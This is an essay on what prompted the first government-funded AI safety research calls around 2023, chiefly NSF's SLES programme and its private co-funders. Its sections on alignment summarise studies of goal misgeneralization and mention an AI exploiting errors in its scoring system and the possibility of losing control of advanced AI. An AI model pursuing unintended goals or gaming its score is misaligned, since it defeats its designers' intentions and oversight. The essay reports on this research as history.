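# What prompted the first government calls for AI safety research, around 2023

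## What counts as a dedicated government AI safety call, and which came first?

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing harm their makers did not intend. Until the early 2020s, research under that name relied mostly on private money, much of it from philanthropists who feared that very capable AI might one day escape human control. Around 2023 governments began to fund it too. In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, invited proposals for a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which it ran with two linked philanthropic bodies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In November the British government founded an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which offered grants to outside researchers in 2024.

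People usually attribute the first government calls for AI safety research to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the public warnings in spring 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and the international AI summits that began that autumn. A funder may spend a year preparing a call, so the closeness of these events to the calls is weak evidence that they prompted them. It is also unclear which call came first. The US military's research agency was funding work on the safety of learning machines in 2017, but whether that counts depends on the definition of "AI safety".

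### From plan to award

A research funder mostly pays other people to do research. The process has several steps, each with its own date. The funder's staff choose a subject and a budget, often after asking researchers what they would propose. They then publish a call (NSF calls it a "solicitation"), which sets out the subject, the money and who may apply. Applicants write proposals, reviewers judge them, and the funder makes awards.

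Agencies usually plan calls out of public view, but some of the planning is occasionally documented. On 15 August 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) briefed likely applicants to a programme called Assured Autonomy. DARPA's invitation, *Assured Autonomy Proposers Day* (2017), described the briefing as an aid to planning and not a formal solicitation. DARPA published the call, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), on 18 August, with responses due in October. DARPA had clearly decided on the programme well before either August date.

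In early 2022, NSF asked the public to suggest topics for the 2023 round of its Convergence Accelerator, a programme separate from SLES. Murphy (2022), in *Action*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, urged supporters of AI safety to send coordinated replies by the deadline of 28 February. He quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher whom NSF had funded, who said that a similar coordinated response had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, with $9 million in funding. This is only one participant's account of what moved the agency, but it shows that applicants thought the real decision was made a year or more before the call.

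NSF published the SLES call on 27 February 2023 and set a 26 May deadline for the first proposals. NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, on 31 October. The GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania that won one of the awards, counted 11 projects.

From here on, a *dedicated AI safety call* means a published invitation to outside researchers that states the safety of AI systems as its purpose and so excludes proposals without a safety aim. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES, 2023) clearly qualifies, because it ruled out proposals on learning-enabled systems "that do not simultaneously focus on their safety". Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to the programme, but SLES still counts as a government call because NSF published it and made the awards.

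The definition excludes much of the public spending that people often count as AI safety funding. For example, it excludes a government's own laboratories, because they hire staff and set their tasks, leaving outside researchers nothing to apply for. The British Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, which grew into AISI, was one such laboratory. So were the AI safety and governance laboratories that the local governments of Shanghai and Beijing set up in 2024, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. AISI is also a state laboratory, but its later grants programme counts as a call.

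General funding for AI research does not count either, even where some of it bears on safety. On 31 March 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) invited proposals on explainable AI, meaning systems whose workings people can follow. Explainability matters for safety, but the call also gave a prominent place to applications in medicine, biology and materials science (NSFC, *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects*, 2023, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology). A researcher could have won funding under it without any interest in safety.

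### Three meanings of "AI safety"

The oldest meaning in use comes from engineering. A car or an aircraft is safe if it behaves dependably, and engineers have long established this by following design standards and then testing the product. Machine learning complicates this because, as DARPA (2017) explained when it announced Assured Autonomy, existing methods of assurance assume that a system stops learning once it is in use. One alternative is to show that a driverless car has no more accidents per mile than a human driver, but DARPA judged that this alone would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gives little confidence about rare disasters. The programme therefore aimed for what DARPA calls continual assurance, meaning evidence that a system is safe and works correctly, which engineers can update as the system changes.

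The second meaning concerns what an AI system is trying to do. An alignment failure occurs when a system pursues, perhaps very capably, a goal its designers did not intend. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives a toy example. A programmer trains an agent to reach a goal square on a grid. The square is green during training, and the agent learns to go to green squares, though the programmer believes it has learned to reach the goal. The agent has not malfunctioned, and it may score perfectly until someone makes a different square green. The worry about advanced AI is that the same kind of error in a far more capable system could lead to people losing control of it.

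These two meanings overlap, since an unintended goal is also a failure of dependability, but they developed in different communities. Ellis and his co-authors are engineers writing about autonomous vehicles, and they treat AI safety as one neighbouring field whose methods could help them. They also complain that it mostly studies agents in artificial environments, not physical robots. On the other side, a commenter called Larks predicted under Murphy's post that NSF would fund work called "AI safety" that had little to do with the problem the forum's members cared about, and that the grants would go to academics in related fields who had relabelled their work.

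In its third meaning, AI safety covers harm to society from the way people deploy AI, including harm from systems that work exactly as designed. Examples are unfair decisions about loans or jobs and large volumes of fake text. AISI calls part of this *systemic AI safety*, which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI, as distinct from testing the models.

Others define AI safety differently. At a workshop in February 2025, NSF's grantees and other safety researchers could not agree on one concise definition. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu, Durrett and colleagues, 2025) grouped the participants' answers by whether safety concerned the states a system may enter, the adversaries who attack it, or the people who deal with it. Many researchers would call the second group security. NSF had excluded research on defence against adversaries from SLES, so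 its grantees were working with a broader idea of safety than the call that funded them. The distinction between safety and security is even less clear in Chinese. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) notes that the usual term, 人工智能安全, covers both.

### The candidates

If AI safety means dependable engineered systems, DARPA issued a dedicated call more than five years before NSF did. Its Assured Autonomy programme aimed to guarantee the safety and performance of autonomous systems that learn, and the call was open to outside bidders. The trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, in *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), gave the example of unmanned aircraft sharing controlled airspace with passenger planes. The call meets every part of the definition above. Other US programmes came close to meeting it. In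 December 2018 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced two programmes on attacks against AI systems, and DARPA added a third in February 2019, but these three were about security. In 2022 DARPA asked for new kinds of AI that would be "robust, assured, and, therefore, trustworthy".

SLES resembles DARPA's programme and even shares the phrase "learning-enabled". Alur and colleagues write that the safety of autonomous systems in control and robotics was the catalyst for SLES. Speaking to Federal News Network about the programme, NSF official Michael Littman likewise described a question about software that keeps adapting after its release, and the outlet compared the approach to the safety principles behind bridges and airplanes. On this evidence, much of SLES was an established engineering concern moving from a military funder to a civilian one, rather than a sudden civilian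 discovery of AI safety.

Under the second meaning, SLES has a much better claim. The NSF solicitation lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among undesirable behaviours, which describes the alignment problem. NSF also invited methods for reverse-engineering the internal logic of learned models, a research area popular among alignment researchers. SLES was the first of these calls to put alignment in scope under the heading of safety, but it was not an alignment programme, because applicants could win a grant without working on either subject.

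China's candidate is a call on basic research in generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. NSFC's guide for applicants, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, lists six research directions, the fourth of which is aligning large models with human values and safety. The call therefore included safety research but was not dedicated to it, since applicants could instead propose a more efficient network architecture or a model for the finance industry. The funding was also small, at 500,000 yuan for each of six projects. The total, about $420,000, was roughly half the maximum for one of the smaller SLES grants.

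The guide is undated, but Hong Kong Baptist University circulated the call to its staff with a deadline of 12 January 2024, so NSFC must have published it before then. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, mentions a new grant programme for generative AI safety and evaluation "announced last December", which is probably the same one. It also reported that, in Concordia AI's judgement, the Chinese state had yet to make a major investment in safety research. The NSFC call is good evidence that a Chinese funder took up alignment in 2023, but it is neither a dedicated AI safety call nor the first.

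The order changes again under the third meaning. By 2019, NSF and Amazon were jointly funding research on fairness in AI, which responds to harm from deployment, though neither called it AI safety. Among calls that used that term, AISI's 2024 systemic safety grants were the first to focus mainly on society's exposure to AI.

The claim that government calls for AI safety research began in 2023 needs qualifying. SLES was the first dedicated call from a civilian funder that used the vocabulary of AI safety and was broad enough to include alignment. If military funders are included, DARPA was first by a wide margin.

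### A strategy without a call

Some US officials had thought about alignment by 2019, so a complete lack of government awareness does not explain why civilian funders waited until 2023. The 2019 update of the national strategy for AI research made the safety and security of AI systems one of its main headings. In a reply to Larks, Murphy noted that it covered misspecified goals and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The strategy also raised the possibility of AI that substantially rewrites its own software, and called for research on confining such systems during evaluation and on inferring users' values.

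No dedicated civilian call followed for more than three years. Under the same heading, the officials listed what agencies had begun since 2016: guidance on automated vehicles, a military commitment to AI safety, and the IARPA and DARPA programmes on attacks. None of the new research programmes was about long-term alignment. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reused text from the two earlier plans and found the 2019 strategies still broadly valid. Official recognition of the problem therefore did not lead to a call by itself, but it gave advocates something to cite, since NSF linked to the 2019 strategy in its request for topics.

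### Dates, and what a trigger can do

The table covers the period when the supposed causes and the calls occurred. Its start date for the SLES negotiations is based on machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks's announcement of the call, *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, which says the call came "after a year of negotiation".

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2022 | Murphy asks for coordinated replies to NSF's request for Convergence Accelerator topics | Planning |
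| About February 2022 | SLES negotiations begin, counting back from Hendrycks's "year" | Planning |
| 28 February 2022 | Replies to NSF's request fall due | Planning |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Outside event |
| 27 February 2023 | NSF publishes the SLES solicitation | Dedicated call |
| 31 March 2023 | NSFC dates its notice on explainable AI | General AI funding |
| April 2023 | UK government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce | State laboratory |
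| May 2023 | White House updates the US research strategy | Strategy |
| 26 May 2023 | First SLES deadline | Proposals |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, which ranks AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war | Outside event |
| September 2023 | UK government renames the body the Frontier AI Taskforce | State laboratory |
| 31 October 2023 | NSF announces the first SLES awards | Awards |
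| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Outside event |
| November 2023 | UK government turns the Taskforce into AISI | State laboratory |
| Probably December 2023 | NSFC publishes its call on generative AI | Call with alignment as one of six directions |
| 16 January 2024 | Second SLES deadline | Proposals |
| 18–22 January 2024 | NSFC accepts applications on generative AI | Proposals |
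| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, where the UK government announces AISI's systemic safety grants | Outside event and announcement |
| October 2024 | AISI opens the grants to applicants | Dedicated call |
| February 2025 | UK government renames AISI the AI Security Institute | State laboratory |
| 26 February 2025 | SLES grantees meet at the University of Pennsylvania | Results |

A *trigger* is an event that altered a call in at least one of four ways. It can start a call that nobody was planning, change the content of one already in preparation (for instance by adding chatbots to a text about robots), raise or cut the budget, or bring publication forward or delay it. People who say that ChatGPT "caused" a programme seldom specify which of these they mean, and evidence for one may not support another.

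An event can have prompted a funder's decision only if it happened before the decision was made, and even then documents or participants' accounts are needed to show that it did. The extinction statement came too late to have started the SLES programme. It appeared four days after the first SLES deadline, when NSF had already fixed the subject, budget and dates, and the first applicants had sent in their proposals. It could still have influenced the reviewing or the second round.

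ChatGPT's role is harder to judge. If Hendrycks's account is right, the talks began about nine months before ChatGPT's release, which rules it out as a trigger in the first sense but leaves the other three open. The publication dates alone would leave all four open, because NSF published the solicitation 89 days after the release.

Governments know the date of a summit in advance and like to have something to announce there, so a summit may affect the timing of a decision made weeks before it. For a scheduled event, the date to compare with the decision is therefore when officials learned the event would take place.

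## What did the NSF programme ask for, and who paid?

Judging whether ChatGPT or any other event changed the content of the SLES call requires knowing what NSF asked for and how much say its private partners had.

### Budget and eligibility

NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in fiscal year 2024, on about nine awards a year. A Foundation project could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and a Synergy project up to $1.5 million over at most four. NSF expected to make up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each deadline, which would total $10 million at the maximum amounts (5 × $0.8 million + 4 × $1.5 million). It announced $10.9 million for the first round, slightly more than planned.

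These are ordinary sums for academic computer science. The largest possible grant, spread over four years, came to $375,000 a year for the whole project. That can support a university research group but would not pay for training a leading language model.

Only US universities, colleges and non-profit research organisations could apply. A company such as Google could not lead a project, although the call's sample personnel list includes an unpaid collaborator from a corporation. NSF limited each researcher to one proposal per deadline and two awards over the life of the programme, which kept a few well-known laboratories from taking most of the money. One stated aim was to create a community of researchers, so NSF told grantees to budget for an annual meeting.

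### What applicants had to show

NSF objected mainly to the way ordinary machine learning is tested. Researchers usually score a system on a fixed set of examples, which NSF called "pointwise" evaluation. A high score shows that the system handles those examples, but gives limited assurance about how it will handle unfamiliar conditions. A larger set of examples may not help. Federal News Network gave the example of a facial recognition system, which will do much better after training on 120 faces with an even spread of skin tones than after training on 10,000 white faces. Littman told the outlet that systems trained on limited data take shortcuts.

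NSF wanted end-to-end safety guarantees, which cover what the whole system does in the world and not only how well its learned part performs. Such a guarantee is always conditional, with roughly the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the chance of this kind of harm is below this number". NSF required applicants to state the assumptions explicitly.

NSF accepted that nobody may be able to check a learned component on every possible input. It suggested that researchers generate test data systematically from operating environments that are "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)". Assumptions can still fail in ways nobody anticipated, which NSF called "unknown unknowns", so it also asked for better ways to monitor a system for hazards and odd behaviour, including after its release. NSF said that safety may in some cases require looking inside a trained model to find behaviour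 that external tests would miss, but it made this work optional.

NSF would consider the SLES programme a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system was safe to release into an unpredictable environment, and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence.

### An invented proposal

Every applicant had to describe the project under four headings: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of them, and reviewers used the same headings as criteria.

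Under *Components*, the team describes the part of the cart that learns, a neural network that finds people in the camera image. The team must also justify using a learned component, and its reason is that hand-written rules work poorly with wheelchairs, crutches and people stepping out from behind doors. The brakes and speed control run on conventional software.

The *Rationale* explains in plain language what safety means for this cart and why it matters. The team promises that the moving cart will hit a person in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters. Promising that the network finds 99% of the people in its images would not be enough, because a person it misses may be directly in front of the cart rather than at the far end of the corridor.

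The *Safety Plan* gives the assumptions and a method for checking the promise. The team assumes that the cart travels at 1.5 metres per second, that people walk no faster, and that on a dry floor the brakes slow the cart by 1.5 metres per second each second. If the cart takes 0.3 seconds to react, it rolls 0.45 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking. It needs 1.3 seconds to stop, during which a person walking towards it covers 1.95 metres. The network must therefore detect people at least 3.15 metres away.

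This calculation turns a guarantee about the whole cart into a requirement for the network. It also shows when the guarantee no longer holds, for example if a child runs or someone has just mopped the floor. For conditions not on the list, the team adds a monitor that slows the cart to a crawl whenever the camera image differs too much from the training images. The team might also study the network's internal logic and find that it recognises staff by their uniforms and overlooks patients in gowns.

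*Validation* is the plan for gathering evidence. If the cart completes *n* independent simulated encounters without hitting anyone, the team can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it therefore needs about 300,000 encounters without a collision. The simulator should include more dim corridors and sudden crossings than a real hospital has, so that any error in the estimate is likely to overstate the risk. The team then tests a small model of the cart, and finally a full-sized one among mannequins. For a Synergy grant, NSF required experiments with an actual learning-enabled system.

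The stopping-distance calculation gives a yes-or-no answer, and the simulation gives a number. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a real SLES project on autonomous vehicles, also combines yes-or-no judgements with numerical measures of safety.

The four headings suit a cart better than a chatbot, because a chatbot has no equivalent of a stopping distance and a team would first have to decide which answers count as harmful. NSF still included general-purpose models that people later adapt to many fields, and it let applicants define safety empirically if they could not define it mathematically.

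### Language from alignment research

NSF's examples of undesirable behaviour begin with obvious failures such as prediction errors and crashes. NSF then lists two "silent failures", which are reporting unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data and "competently achieving unintended objectives". Alignment researchers had recently been studying the second kind, in which a machine works well but pursues the wrong goal, under the name *goal misgeneralization*. Most safety engineering deals instead with machines that break or make mistakes.

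*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the same kind of error as the green-square example, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

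The original levels could not have revealed this error, no matter how many the researchers used. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The result supports NSF's case for systematically varied data, though in CoinRun the researchers already knew what to vary.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave a more careful definition. The system must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition does not require the system to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

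They also showed why this can be worse than a breakdown. They took an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot, and paired it with a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed the new bot and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing usually scores about zero in this game, so the agent that competently followed the wrong bot scored lower than an incompetent one would have.

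NSF did not say where its phrase came from, but much of the surrounding text resembles *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a research agenda for the field. The paper's abstract begins almost exactly as the call does.

| Subject | NSF's call | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | AI systems are growing in size, gaining new capabilities and entering "high-stakes settings" | The same three points in the same order |
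| Ordinary testing | "Pointwise" tests give limited assurance | "Pointwise" training and testing have limited effectiveness |
| Surprises | Systems need resilience to "unknown unknowns" | Current systems are brittle in the face of "unknown unknowns" |
| Confidence | Unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data is a silent failure | Calibration on unfamiliar data is the greater challenge |
| Wrong goals | "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Competent errors", such as skilfully booking a flight to the wrong city |
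| Adversaries | Out of scope | A main part of the agenda |

Most of these phrases were widely used, and NSF staff could have found any of them elsewhere. The opening sentence is much less likely to be a coincidence. Whoever drafted it very probably worked from the 2021 paper or something derived from it. The paper came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so this wording, at least, can be explained without ChatGPT.

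However, NSF adopted only part of the agenda. It left out proposals to teach machines human values such as wellbeing and to build systems that can reason about moral philosophy. It also stressed precise specifications and mathematical proof, which belong more to the engineering tradition behind DARPA's programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors had warned that safety methods developed for ordinary software would probably not carry over to machine learning.

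The call was broad enough that Hendrycks could announce it as a request for "empirical AI safety research", while Open Philanthropy described the projects as "aimed at finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems".

### What NSF ruled out

NSF rejected proposals that applied existing machine learning methods without addressing issues such as uncertainty or changing conditions. It also excluded work that increases safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard tasks, such as higher accuracy.

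*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, explains the reasoning behind this second rule. One of its examples is anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore build a more accurate classifier and present the improvement in anomaly detection as safety research. But developers were going to make classifiers more accurate anyway, so the work would add no extra safety. It would also make AI more capable, which can help or harm safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects *capabilities externalities*.

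In *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, Hendrycks wrote that NSF had put research with high capabilities externalities "explicitly out of scope", and quoted the rule on downstream effects as proof. One reader disagreed, interpreting the rule as excluding only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On this reading, the rule would still allow research that improved a model's situational awareness (roughly, its knowledge of itself and its circumstances), or that produced insights more useful for building powerful systems than for making them safe.

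NSF's rule concerns how a project improves safety and does not mention the project's other effects. Suppose a team invents a tool for inspecting the internal logic of language models, and developers mostly use it to make the models more capable. The project would still be in scope because the safety benefit comes directly from the inspection. Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended that researchers measure how their methods affect general capabilities as well as safety. NSF did not include this measurement in the four headings or the review criteria. Individual reviewers may have considered the issue, but the call did not require them to.

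Even the narrower rule did not fit well with how NSF promoted the programme. According to Federal News Network, Littman said the programme aimed to improve a system's results over time as it received more data, and not only to keep it from getting worse. A proposal that offered only such improvement would have risked rejection under NSF's own call.

The programme excluded research on defence against adversaries, which was a larger and more established body of work. An adversary might, for example, alter a malicious program just enough for a learned virus detector to miss it. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider this problem part of alignment, because an AI system trained to maximise a score given by another may find and exploit errors in the scoring system, much as a human attacker would.

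NSF gave no reason for the exclusion, but it probably wanted to avoid paying for the same research under two programmes. When SLES opened, NSF was already accepting computer security proposals year-round under *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (2021). R&D World reported that NSF had also funded a $10 million, five-year centre whose tasks included defending trained models against adversarial inputs. The division makes administrative sense but is hard to apply in the laboratory, because a team looking for the worst conditions its hospital cart might meet would use many of the same methods as a team looking for ways to attack it.

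### The private money and its terms

The call carries the logos of NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy granted $5 million of the planned $20 million and classed the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's $5 million was the whole private share. NSF's call did not include a breakdown, and Hendrycks thanked Open Philanthropy only for funding "a portion". Good Ventures appears as a separate partner, but Open Philanthropy usually recommended grants for Good Ventures to pay, so the two names may well refer to the same $5 million. If so, NSF contributed $3 for every private dollar. A second private contribution would lower that ratio, though there is no sign of one in the call or in Open Philanthropy's description of its grant.

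The donors did not get projects of their own, and NSF required all grantees to acknowledge the partners' support, which suggests that it pooled the money. NSF also controlled the selection. Its staff chose the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts for each proposal, and a programme officer then made a recommendation to a division director. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and see the proposals, the panels' summaries and anonymised reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

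Under the terms of the call, Open Philanthropy's staff had no vote on which projects won, but some people in the AI safety community misunderstood this. One forum commenter argued that most of the winning projects were probably relevant to very advanced AI, because Open Philanthropy's staff helped to evaluate them and would not have picked irrelevant ones.

A donor in this position has most of its influence before the call appears, when it can offer money for a programme the agency might not otherwise run and negotiate over the subject and the rules. In *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, Hendrycks called Open Philanthropy's support "essential to creating this opportunity". He was in a position to know, but he was not neutral. The acknowledgements in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* show that he had held fellowships from both Open Philanthropy and NSF. Still, his claim is plausible.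 NSF already had a general programme on the strengths and limits of AI algorithms, so it could have funded some safety research without a special call.

The evidence on who shaped the wording is weaker. NSF described the programme as building on the "joint goals" of the three partners. The overlap with the 2021 paper shows that the text included ideas from the donors' side of the field, but not who put them there. NSF's own staff may have found the paper useful, and the demand for formal guarantees suggests that they had firm ideas of their own.

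Once the proposals were in, the donors could affect the choice of winners only through the rules that the partners had already agreed. NSF shared the grantees' annual and final reports with them. The donors also had access to the proposals, so they could see which American academics wanted to work on AI safety, including those NSF turned down.

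## Did ChatGPT cause the NSF programme?

ChatGPT almost certainly did not start the SLES programme, because NSF seems to have been negotiating it for about nine months before OpenAI released the chatbot. ChatGPT could still have led to late changes in the text, and it clearly changed how people described the programme.

### Why people suspect ChatGPT

NSF published the call 89 days after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots were constantly in the news. NSF began it by observing that AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities", which many readers in February 2023 would have taken as a reference to ChatGPT. One reader of Hendrycks's announcement cited the call and Sydney, the erratic chatbot Microsoft had just added to Bing, as signs that intellectuals were coming to accept AI safety as a subject.

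Michael Littman, who ran NSF's AI division, also connected the agency's work with ChatGPT. He told Federal News Network that NSF was trying to "respond to the moment" now that AI had caught the public's imagination. However, he was talking about NSF's AI research in general, and gave the interview after the SLES proposals had come in. His remark is good evidence of the mood at NSF in 2023, but not of why the agency had begun work on SLES.

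The wording of the call is also weak evidence that ChatGPT prompted the programme. Its opening closely follows the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which already discussed safety problems raised by "recent large-scale models". People in the field were worried about the growth of these models well before ChatGPT was released. NSF's description of the programme does not mention ChatGPT, chatbots or generative AI, as it probably would have if a chatbot had prompted the programme. The applications it lists include medicine, criminal justice, finance and "cyber-physical systems", which are software-controlled systems such as cars and power grids.

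### A year of negotiation

The main evidence that ChatGPT did not cause the programme is Hendrycks's statement that the call came "after a year of negotiation", which would put the first talks in about February 2022. "A year" is obviously a round figure, but even if the talks took only six months, they began in late August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. For ChatGPT to have started them, they would have to have taken less than a quarter of the time Hendrycks gave.

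It also seems unlikely that NSF could have done the work in 89 days, with Christmas in the middle. Officials from three NSF divisions had to settle the subject, the budget and the rules with outside donors. NSF was much slower with the Convergence Accelerator. It collected topic suggestions until 28 February 2022 and announced its choice on 3 March 2023, before it had issued the call for proposals.

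In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. This was slightly more than it gave to SLES. The funding is a reason to discount his claim that Open Philanthropy's support was essential, but it gave him no obvious motive to exaggerate how long the talks lasted. He was telling researchers about a funding opportunity, and nobody was then arguing about whether ChatGPT had caused it. He did not say who took part in the talks or which side approached the other first.

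An open letter in March 2023 asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Like the extinction statement, it came too late to have started the programme.

One of the officials behind SLES had her own reasons to want this kind of research six months before ChatGPT. Pavithra Prabhakar, a computer scientist at Kansas State University, joined NSF on 9 May 2022. Her faculty profile, Kansas State University's *Pavithra Prabhakar*, describes her as a founding programme director of SLES. *Computer science professor serving as program director for National Science Foundation* (Guggisberg, 2022) quoted her on her priorities as she took up the job. She called the safety and reliability of intelligent software in driverless cars and robotic surgery "the need of the hour". If Hendrycks's date is right, she arrived too late to have begun the talks, but with plenty of time to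 influence the call.

Littman started at NSF in July 2022. He told Baek (2025), in *Man + Machine*, that his reaction to NSF's invitation had been "I missed the really exciting time". He thought the big year for AI had been 2016, when a computer beat a world champion at the board game Go. Littman is the NSF official who spoke most to the press about SLES, but he probably joined several months after the talks began, so we cannot learn much from his interviews about how they started.

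### Robots or advanced AI?

*Science of Safe AI*, the report of the grantees' 2025 workshop, calls robotics and control the "catalyst" for SLES. This is the nearest thing to an explanation from NSF's side. Alur and colleagues also mentioned chatbots and medical advice systems, but as a reason for holding the workshop. On this account, NSF started with robots and turned to chatbots later.

People who knew the programme's history were involved in the event. The University of Pennsylvania's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the day's schedule, lists four NSF managers, the same four whom NSF had named as contacts in the call. At least two of them attended, as did Littman. Only one of the four came from Littman's AI division. The other three worked in the divisions for the foundations of computing and for computer systems and networks, where one would expect to find people interested in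 proofs and physical machines.

However, academics wrote the report, and most SLES grantees had a background in control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (using mathematical logic to prove that a system meets its specification). They had good reason to remember SLES as a programme about robots. They also seem to have narrowed NSF's purpose slightly. NSF wrote in the call that "ensuring system safety requires more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Alur and colleagues explained the launch of SLES with almost the same sentence, but changed "system safety" to "safety of autonomous systems". NSF's version applies to a chatbot at least as well as to a robot. I therefore give more weight to Prabhakar's remark from 2022, which nobody had reason to adjust in hindsight.

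The donors had a different motive, since Open Philanthropy funded the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. But it also funded ordinary safety engineering under that heading. It gave the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, $309,441 for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments.

The two motives could therefore easily lead to a single text. An NSF official worried about surgical robots and a donor worried about superhuman AI would both want researchers to find out how a trained system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, even if they disagreed about which future system mattered most. NSF's staff also knew about the donors' concern. In his first weeks at the agency, Littman decorated his office with an AI-generated picture of a globe made of paper clips. It was a joke about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which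 an AI told to make paper clips converts the whole planet into them.

The engineering motive explains much of what NSF asked for, but not the timing very well. Driverless cars had been a safety problem for years, and DARPA had been funding research on learning machines since 2017. The new factor in 2022 was a donor willing to share the cost of a civilian programme. The donor's interest in advanced AI therefore probably better explains why SLES began when it did, though this conclusion depends heavily on Hendrycks's account.

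### The Convergence Accelerator campaign

Other people were trying to interest NSF in AI safety at almost the same time. NSF's Convergence Accelerator pays teams from universities, companies and other organisations to turn research into something useful within about three years. It chooses new topics each year. For the 2023 round, NSF planned to hold further discussions with up to 12 of the people who suggested topics, and to fund workshops on promising ideas before choosing.

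Shiri Dori-Hacohen, the researcher whose email Murphy quoted, wrote to an AI safety mailing list run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. She argued that several people should send NSF distinct but related proposals. She thought even a small chance of success would be worth the effort, because federal grants would draw new researchers into the field and some would stay after the money ran out. If NSF chose another topic, the proposals might still persuade its programme managers that AI safety was important.

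On 20 January 2022 Murphy took the appeal to a wider audience. He asked volunteers to fill in a short form, and the organisers would then send them a few simple tasks over the five weeks before the deadline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, had recently warned that approaching national security officials about AI could easily go wrong. In response to this concern, Murphy said the campaign was only about research grants and was unlikely to affect policy.

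The organisers' main evidence that such a campaign could work was the 2021 disinformation topic, which Dori-Hacohen credited to coordinated replies. Her figure of $9 million is consistent with NSF's records, which show 12 teams funded in the first phase of a track called Trust and Authenticity in Communications Systems. That would average $750,000 per team. The records do not confirm that the replies led NSF to choose the topic. NSF described the track as complementing work across the federal government to combat misinformation, so officials may have favoured the topic anyway.

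The campaign met serious opposition from people who cared about AI safety. Larks, the commenter who expected academics to relabel their existing work, thought that money was not the problem, because at least four groups of donors already wanted to fund safety research and were struggling to find enough good applicants. These donors also had simple forms and made quick decisions, whereas NSF could take more than six months. Larks expected good safety researchers to go to the private donors, leaving NSF with the rest.

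Murphy answered that the surplus of money might not last, and Larks asked for numbers. NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, and the Accelerator programme was worth only $12.5 million. Larks could not imagine NSF devoting even 2% of its budget, or $170 million, to AI safety in 2023. If researchers did produce enough good proposals to use $170 million, Larks was confident that private donors would fund them.

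Oliver Habryka went further and said that NSF's involvement would probably be bad for the world. According to Murphy's thread, he had talked to several people in the field who had taken government money, and he thought all of them had regretted it because the money distorted their research. He believed that agencies like NSF had derailed whole fields, and gave nanotechnology as an example. He also worried that prestigious research on the dangers of very capable AI might encourage a race to build it, though he said he was still confused about this point. He called his argument a very rough outline. His evidence from conversations is hard to assess because he didn't name the people or the grants.

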